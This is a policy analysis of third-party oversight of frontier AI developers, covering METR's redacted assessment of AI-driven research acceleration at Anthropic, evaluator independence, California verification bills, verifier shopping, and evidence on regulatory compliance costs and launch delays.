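METR's work at Anthropic is the best test so far of whether such an arrangement can survive criticism. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

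METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. One of the main calculations used a combined benchmark score, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Including other developers' models lowered that figure to 1.4. METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

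This estimate was awkward for Anthropic because the company had said in its public risk report in August that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the central estimate just below two in that version and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

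The public statement may well have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold, and someone could notice that only by reading the private report. A law that punishes only false statements would not have covered the omission.

The line also mattered under Anthropic's own safety policy, which has an early-warning threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

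Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's criticism might have prompted the statement, but a company about to sell shares can also face lawsuits for misleading investors, and that risk could explain the timing just as well.

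In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic report on the same subject, judging that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR far deeper access. So at least one developer responded to public criticism by showing the critic more, which is the opposite of what the pessimists would predict.

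This evidence covers only one company over a few months, and the criticism was fairly easy for Anthropic to accept. Amodei had been warning since September that AI was speeding up AI research and had called on the industry to slow down, so METR's main finding supported the company's public message. A finding that Anthropic should withhold a profitable model during its stock market listing would be a much harder test.

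### Deeper access and heavier redaction

Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company could redact any non-public information, although the October announcement described only a narrow right to redact. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

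METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silence because readers know where the gaps are, but those who doubt METR's judgement can't check it.

The redactions don't necessarily mean that relations had soured. Nothing was redacted from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, even though its terms let Anthropic veto the whole review, but they had worked only from the company's internal risk report. The November team saw data on training and computing that would be valuable to competitors. The more an evaluator sees, the more of its evidence is likely to be secret, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of hostility.

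Secrecy weakens one of the main protections against lenient evaluators. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that publishing evidence and methods lets other scientists judge the evaluator as well as the company, which makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring people who will go easy on them. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, also wants developers to publish enough detail about their safety practices for competitors to copy them. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reason for redacting, because a detailed account of how a company trains a model to behave well might help rivals make their models more capable as well as safer.

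Redaction can also move the dispute to someone with more power. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, then endorsed a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the rest. Giving a regulator the full version in confidence would provide the same evidence with less hostility. It would also let a second group of experts check METR's reasoning, though it would expose the company to the ratchet effect.

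### How independent is METR?

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those people. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

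METR is funded by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It therefore avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in the Gujarat pollution audits, where plants paid their own auditors. The free tokens it receives from AI companies are a weaker form of dependence, but they're hard to replace at scale.

The social ties are a fair objection, but they didn't stop METR from criticising Anthropic in May or November. Revocable access is the more serious problem. METR's influence comes from seeing what others can't, so a company could hurt it badly by withdrawing access, even if it pays METR nothing. METR's Rif Saurous described this "soft pressure" to California's senate. A bank can't ask its resident examiners to leave after a harsh report, but Anthropic could end METR's access or not renew it. If METR had softened its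 conclusions slightly to avoid that, readers probably couldn't tell from the published reports.

METR also earns a small part of its income from advising the EU's AI Office on loss-of-control risks. This probably makes it less dependent on the companies, but it might also make cautious company lawyers wonder how much of what METR learns will shape the regulator's next questions, even if METR discloses nothing confidential.

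### From contracts to statute

A law could give evaluators access that a company cannot take away. California's legislators have worked on this in two bills, one on what outside verification should do for a developer and another on who may carry it out.

Under the early version of SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the Attorney General would approve private bodies to certify AI models. Each approval would last three years and require a review of the body's plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers could choose whether to have a model certified. The body would withdraw the certificate if the model stopped meeting its requirements, and the Attorney General could remove a body that lost its independence or let its methods go out of date. Later drafts called these bodies independent verification organisations.

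The developer's incentive was that a certificate would help it defend itself against lawsuits over injury or property damage. In the game models, this protection raises the reward for cooperating. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a similar exchange, with protection against lawsuits over customers' misuse of a model. The case for such a safe harbour depends on the certificate being meaningful. The protection would probably improve relations between developers and the state, but partly by making it harder for people injured by the models to win compensation.

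AB 1405, a bill by assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to register with a state agency before carrying out audits under state law. The agency would also give the public a way to report misconduct. Registration would make it harder for an auditor with a bad record to start again with new clients, but it would not show that an auditor could recognise a dangerous model.

News reports in December 2026 described another bill, which would place auditors inside AI developers. It would require the access that Anthropic and OpenAI now grant by contract, so auditors could criticise a company without risking the loss of that access. But staff might become more guarded in interviews, which produced some of METR's best evidence. An engineer who talks openly to an auditor the company invited may want a lawyer present when the auditor has statutory powers.

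### Regulatory markets and the lenient verifier

Hadfield and Clark (2023) set out the broader idea behind private verification in *Regulatory Markets*. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market. Their scheme would work as follows:

1. A government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
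2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods will achieve those outcomes.
3. Companies must buy oversight from a licensed regulator but may choose which one.
4. The private regulators write detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete to develop better and cheaper methods.
5. The government checks the results and suspends the licence of any private regulator whose clients fall short.

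SB 813 resembles this scheme but is voluntary, since no developer would have to seek a certificate. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write technical rules for AI, whereas private regulators could hire specialists and would profit from inventing better tests. The government would only need to judge results.

Critics object that developers will shop for the most lenient verifier. Their usual example is credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Shopping can do damage even if every verifier is honest. Suppose there are five verifiers with different tests, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing a particular unsafe model. If the state assigns one at random, the chance that the model gets a certificate is 20%. If the developer can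 privately approach all five and use any that passes it, the chance rises to 67%.

As a safeguard, Hadfield and Clark would have the government revoke a lenient regulator's licence. That could work for car accidents, which are frequent enough to count, but it works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose a careful regulator's clients each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year, and a lenient regulator's clients each have a 1 in 100 chance. After overseeing five developers for ten years, the careful regulator would have a 95% chance of a clean record and the lenient one a 61% chance, so the government could easily renew both licences. It would do better to judge regulators on near misses and on faults that a second team finds when it repeats their tests.

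Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modelled such markets as a game in *Both Eyes Open* and found a problem with paying auditors for every fault they find. If companies behave well whenever a good auditor is watching, good auditors find few faults and earn little, so they stop investing in better methods. In the model, it works better to reward auditors for the quality of their methods, whether or not they catch anyone. The government would then need its own way of measuring that quality.

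There are only about half a dozen frontier developers, so a verifier might have just three clients and lose a third of its business if one left. The state could remove much of the pressure to please clients by assigning verifiers and paying them from a common fund, as the Gujarat trial did. But developers could then no longer choose their verifier, and competition for their business was supposed to make the market work. A compromise would let developers choose but require them to disclose every verifier they had approached, and would make each verifier's pass rate public. A developer could still switch after a harsh review, but its customers and the state would be able to see that it had.

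## Measured costs and delays

Bills that would put verifiers inside AI companies are likely to revive the objection that oversight slows development. The objection combines four possible effects: spending on compliance, later product releases, products kept out of a market, and research that never starts. Compliance spending is the easiest to estimate and probably the least important to a frontier developer. Research that never starts could matter most, but there is no invoice or launch date from which to measure the loss.

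There is little direct evidence on AI laws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged it too early to assess in detail how the new transparency rules would affect risk management. Most of the good data therefore comes from laws on privacy, medical devices and employment.

### The cost of compliance

There seems to be no official estimate of what SB 53 costs developers. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis covers costs to the state, such as the cost of enforcing the whistleblower rules.

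The most detailed figures for Europe come from the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a think tank. It estimated the cost of meeting the duties for general-purpose models in the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which it considered the most demanding version under negotiation.

| Operations used in training | Investment in the model | Internal tests | Outside tests | Documents and quality management | Total | Share of investment |
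|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.36 million | €0.10 million | €0.36 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.48 million | €0.14 million | €0.36 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €0.64 million | €0.41 million | €0.36 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The figures for internal tests are based on five extra staff working for three months on the smallest model and just over five months on the largest. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, which gave it a reason to estimate low, but some of its choices raised the total, such as using San Francisco salaries. It did not include the cost of incident reports, and the final Act differs from the draft. Even if the true cost were ten times the estimate, it would still be less than 1% of the investment in the largest model.

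A more serious omission is delay. Suppose the five months of tests began only after training and held up the release of a model that would have earned €50 million a month. The developer would go without €250 million over those months, far more than the €1.4 million it spent on compliance. If the developer tested the model during training, or would have run most of the tests anyway, the extra delay might be close to zero. The cost of compliance as a share of investment is therefore a poor guide to delay.

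Smaller companies face a different set of European rules. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports an estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office that a "high-risk" system would cost about $600,000 to bring into compliance and $100,000 a year after that. The article also notes that the code of practice for general-purpose models contains no cost figure. According to Verdict, the European Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" compared with companies that prove compliance in other ways, but it offered this as a reason to sign rather than a measurement.

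### Fixed costs and size thresholds

Much compliance work is the same for large and small companies. Suppose it costs $2 million a year. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but 40% for a company with $5 million, which would probably have to close or sell itself. This is a good reason to exempt small companies. As McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains, SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue towards its $500 million threshold, so a company can't escape the main duties by splitting in two.

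A threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it. If crossing a $500 million revenue threshold costs a company $2 million, and it makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it needs about $10 million in extra sales to break even. A company just below the threshold might put off a small expansion, but not a large one. The incentive affects only companies within about 2% of the threshold, and a fast-growing AI company could pass through that range in weeks.

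Thresholds can do more damage when many firms are close to them. In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen followed 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. Larger firms were generally more likely to hold patents, but the share of firms with patents dropped sharply just below 50 employees. Firms just below the threshold also increased their patenting less when demand for their exports grew. This weaker response is better evidence of the threshold's effect than the drop alone, because firms of different sizes may differ in many other ways.

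Aghion and colleagues fitted an economic model to these data and estimated that the rules reduced total innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The loss was confined to incremental inventions, apparently because firms that expected a major breakthrough thought it worth the cost of crossing the threshold.

Most frontier developers are far above SB 53's revenue threshold, so its training threshold of 10^26 operations is more relevant. A developer could stop just short of it, though Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) points out that the count includes later fine-tuning, which makes it harder to avoid the law by splitting training into stages. The law firm also cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about ten models would reach the threshold by 2026. Ten models would be too few to repeat the French study, because one developer's ordinary business decision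 could create or hide a gap below the threshold.

### Late releases in Europe

Several companies have released AI products late in Europe or withheld them, and either they or a regulator gave a legal reason.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information about privacy |
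| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Meta's use of Europeans' posts to train AI |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Licence excluded developers based in the EU | "Unpredictable" regulation, mainly data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | The Digital Markets Act, a competition law |

All of these cases began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Some companies may have been preparing for those duties, but they cited privacy and competition law as their reasons. The cases are therefore good evidence that European regulation can delay AI products, but they provide little evidence about whether safety disclosure does so.

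Companies also have an interest in the reasons they give for delays. Apple was in a dispute with the Commission over the Digital Markets Act, and withholding a popular feature was a way to put pressure on the Commission. Some delays also benefited users. Before Bard's European launch, Google gave people more information about how it used their data and more control over it, so the four-month delay was not purely a loss.

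### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The service returned in late April, after OpenAI responded. Because the ban was sudden and applied only to Italy, economists could compare programmers there with those elsewhere in Europe.

The first result came within three weeks, when Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered. They used records of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The 50% figure covers only software releases, which are rare, and only users who listed an employer or other organisation. Three broader measures of those users' activity showed no significant change.

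The same economists replaced it with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which examined more than 36,000 users and found that the ban had no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of their output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban, perhaps because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. Experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer reported problems. *Beyond Code* (2025) instead estimated that open-source developers' productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban, and found no significant difference from the pre-ban level after it ended.

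Estimates of the ban's effect therefore range from a 50% fall to no effect, depending on what researchers counted and whom they compared. The ban was also easy to get around. Searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, jumped in Italy, and other AI coding tools still worked. Programmers rely on AI much more now, so a similar suspension would probably do more damage. But these studies measure users' losses when a regulator removes a product, so they don't show what a developer loses by publishing a safety plan.

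### Surveys of regulatory burden

Surveys tend to report much heavier burdens than The Future Society's estimate, but the organisations behind them often have a stake in the answer.

The App Association's *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs* compares small technology companies in Europe and the United States. In the EU and UK, 58% of developers reported launch delays "driven" by regulation, and 60% of firms reported delayed access to frontier models. The association estimated that delays cost each firm between $109,000 and $375,000 a year. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* adds that a third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, while 60% had made no such changes. The association is a trade group, and Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half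 of its funding. Because the survey asked about regulation in general, its results can't separate the effects of the AI Act from those of privacy law, and the Act applies to British companies only if they do business in the EU.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, commissioned another survey from the consultancy Strand Partners. According to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act challenges 68% of European businesses, AWS report finds*, 68% of companies found the AI Act hard to interpret. Companies unsure of their duties were likely to invest nearly 30% less in AI over the next year. Uncertainty might explain the lower investment, but companies that plan to use little AI also have little reason to study the Act. AWS sells tools that help customers comply, so it could benefit if compliance seems difficult.

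Deloitte's *AI Act Survey 2024* (2024) found more divided opinions. In it, 39% of companies expected the Act to give them more legal certainty, about 35% disagreed, and a quarter expected little difference. Almost half had not seriously begun to prepare, which means many of these answers were guesses. Deloitte also sells compliance advice.

In an earlier survey on a draft of the Act, the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), the AI company association Hub France IA warned of extra costs, slower innovation and lower valuations for start-ups, and called for changes to reduce the burden. ActuIA reports that 113 start-ups and 7 venture capital funds took part, and that nearly a third of respondents expected their own AI to count as high-risk. The respondents were predicting the effects of rules that legislators later changed.

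What founders say about relocating can differ widely from what their companies do. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* describes a 2026 survey in which 24% of founders had moved their headquarters because of regulation or were considering it. The Commission's researchers put the relocation rate for venture-backed start-ups, for any reason, at between 3.3% and 4.3%. Founders can consider a move without making one, and saying that they are considering it may encourage politicians to relax the rules.

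Medical device makers have made similar complaints for years. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of research on European device rules, notes that until 2026 the claim that delays under those rules reduce innovation rested largely on companies' own reports. The AI surveys are also limited because most respondents were start-ups or businesses that use AI, while disclosure laws such as SB 53 apply mainly to frontier developers.

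### Products and investment after the EU's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that about a third of available apps left the store when the law took effect and that the rate of new apps fell by 47.2%. Using an economic model, they estimated the long-run loss to consumers at about a third of the value they got from apps, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

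Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that the study had wrongly attributed Google's own removal of apps to the law. Google had begun removing outdated and poor-quality apps at about the same time. It had also changed how it reviewed apps and ranked them in searches, which might explain some of the fall in new ones. Apple's app store lost far less than a third of its apps. This is a strong objection to the study's estimate, because a law that drove a third of apps out of one store should have had a visible effect on the other.

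A survey within the app study avoids part of this problem. Of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had chosen not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey relies on developers' own explanations and leaves out those who had quit the business. The results still suggest that the law stopped some products, though probably far fewer than the app store data imply.

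Venture investment also fell. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) describes a study by Jia, Jin and Wagman, who found 26.1% fewer monthly deals in EU start-ups after the GDPR than the US trend would have predicted. The youngest companies and those that relied most on data saw larger falls. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (2025), Jia, Jin and colleagues found that deals led by American investors fell by 20.63%. Deals by European investors fell by 12.98%, but that could be due to chance. Two of the four economists acknowledged outside support from Data Catalyst.

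The comparison with the United States may exaggerate Europe's loss. If an investor backs a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin, Europe loses one deal, but the gap between Europe and the United States grows by two. Researchers found a similar fall when they compared Europe with the rest of the world, which makes this less of a concern.

GDPR is stricter than SB 53. It limits how companies may use personal data, and 38% of the surveyed app developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. Requiring a company to publish a safety plan doesn't take away a source of income in the same way. Workplace inspections in the United States, which enforced existing rules, had no detectable effect on jobs or sales. AI disclosure laws probably cost companies less than GDPR did, unless the information they reveal helps competitors or leads to lawsuits.

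### Faster AI progress in 2026

AI research sped up while the European and Californian disclosure laws were in force, and METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. AI was also doing more of the research, which could have sped up progress enough to hide any delay the laws caused. Because the laws covered most leading developers, there is no good comparison group for measuring such a delay.

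METR's estimate is also too rough to detect a small effect from the laws, such as a drop in the true figure from 2.1 to 2. Even if the estimate had shown progress slowing, a chip shortage or a run of failed experiments could have been responsible.

Preparing the report that SB 53 requires at release might also delay customers' access to a model without slowing research inside the company. Faster progress could make a fixed delay matter more, because each model might lead the market for less time. A 30-day wait uses up a sixth of a six-month lead, but a third of a three-month lead.

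### Delay and uncertainty

The unpredictable review times that angered developers under the US federal framework could be costly even if the average review took no longer. Suppose a developer loses $1 million for every day a launch slips past its planned date, because it has already rented computing and promised the model to customers. If every government review takes 30 days, the developer can plan for day 30 and launch on time. If half of reviews take 5 days and half take 55, the average is still 30, but a developer that plans for day 30 will be 25 days late half the time, at an expected cost of $12.5 million. It could plan for day 55 instead, but would then give up 25 days of sales.

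Medical devices provide some of the best evidence on this kind of uncertainty. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) reports that the first high-risk device of its kind took 34%, or 7.2 months, longer to get US approval than later ones. Stern estimates that the extra wait cost $6.7 million, on top of the average $94 million cost of bringing such a device to market, according to Fierce Biotech's *Device industry suffers from first-mover disadvantage due to FDA regs*. Private companies with revenue under $500 million made 14% of the later devices but only 7% of the first ones, which is consistent with small companies being less able to afford the wait.

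In *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel a device was. This suggests that the delays for the first devices did not come mainly from regulators needing time to understand new technology. Approval times fell substantially when the regulator published objective guidelines. An earlier abstract of the study, with the same title, reported a fall of about 40% for later devices. Developers who go through the unpublished US review of frontier models are in a similar position to the makers of those first devices, except that nothing they learn becomes public guidance for the next company.

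Uncertainty can also affect which research companies pursue. *How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process?* found that regulatory uncertainty slowed the move from research to practical uses in nanomedicine, particularly for emerging topics. In crop science, *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* cites research in which companies suspended further investment when decisions took more than six years, but not when regulators made timely and consistent decisions. The article reports that new foods could earn an average return of 21.3%, within the range companies usually aim for, after an approval process of 12 to 18 months. A wait that long would be much worse for an AI developer, whose model might be obsolete by the end of it.

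Regulation still has costs when there is less uncertainty. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) studied cases where US officials relaxed the rules for certain established types of device. Companies then produced more and better new technology, and small firms with little regulatory experience improved most. This is fairly direct evidence that approval rules had discouraged research, though officials knew these devices well enough to feel safe relaxing the rules.

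The benefits of testing can also justify the delay. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared European medical device rules with the stricter American ones. More testing kept products off the market for longer, but doctors and patients learned more about which ones worked. In their economic model, US requirements were about right and Europe would have gained from more testing. An AI evaluation that finds a serious fault before release could justify a delay for the same reason, but time spent waiting for an official to read a submission doesn't benefit users.

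The 19-day withdrawal of Anthropic's models was short by the standards of medical devices, but no one knew in advance when it would end. Published deadlines would reduce this uncertainty only if regulators had enough staff to meet them, because companies soon stop planning around deadlines that regulators regularly miss.
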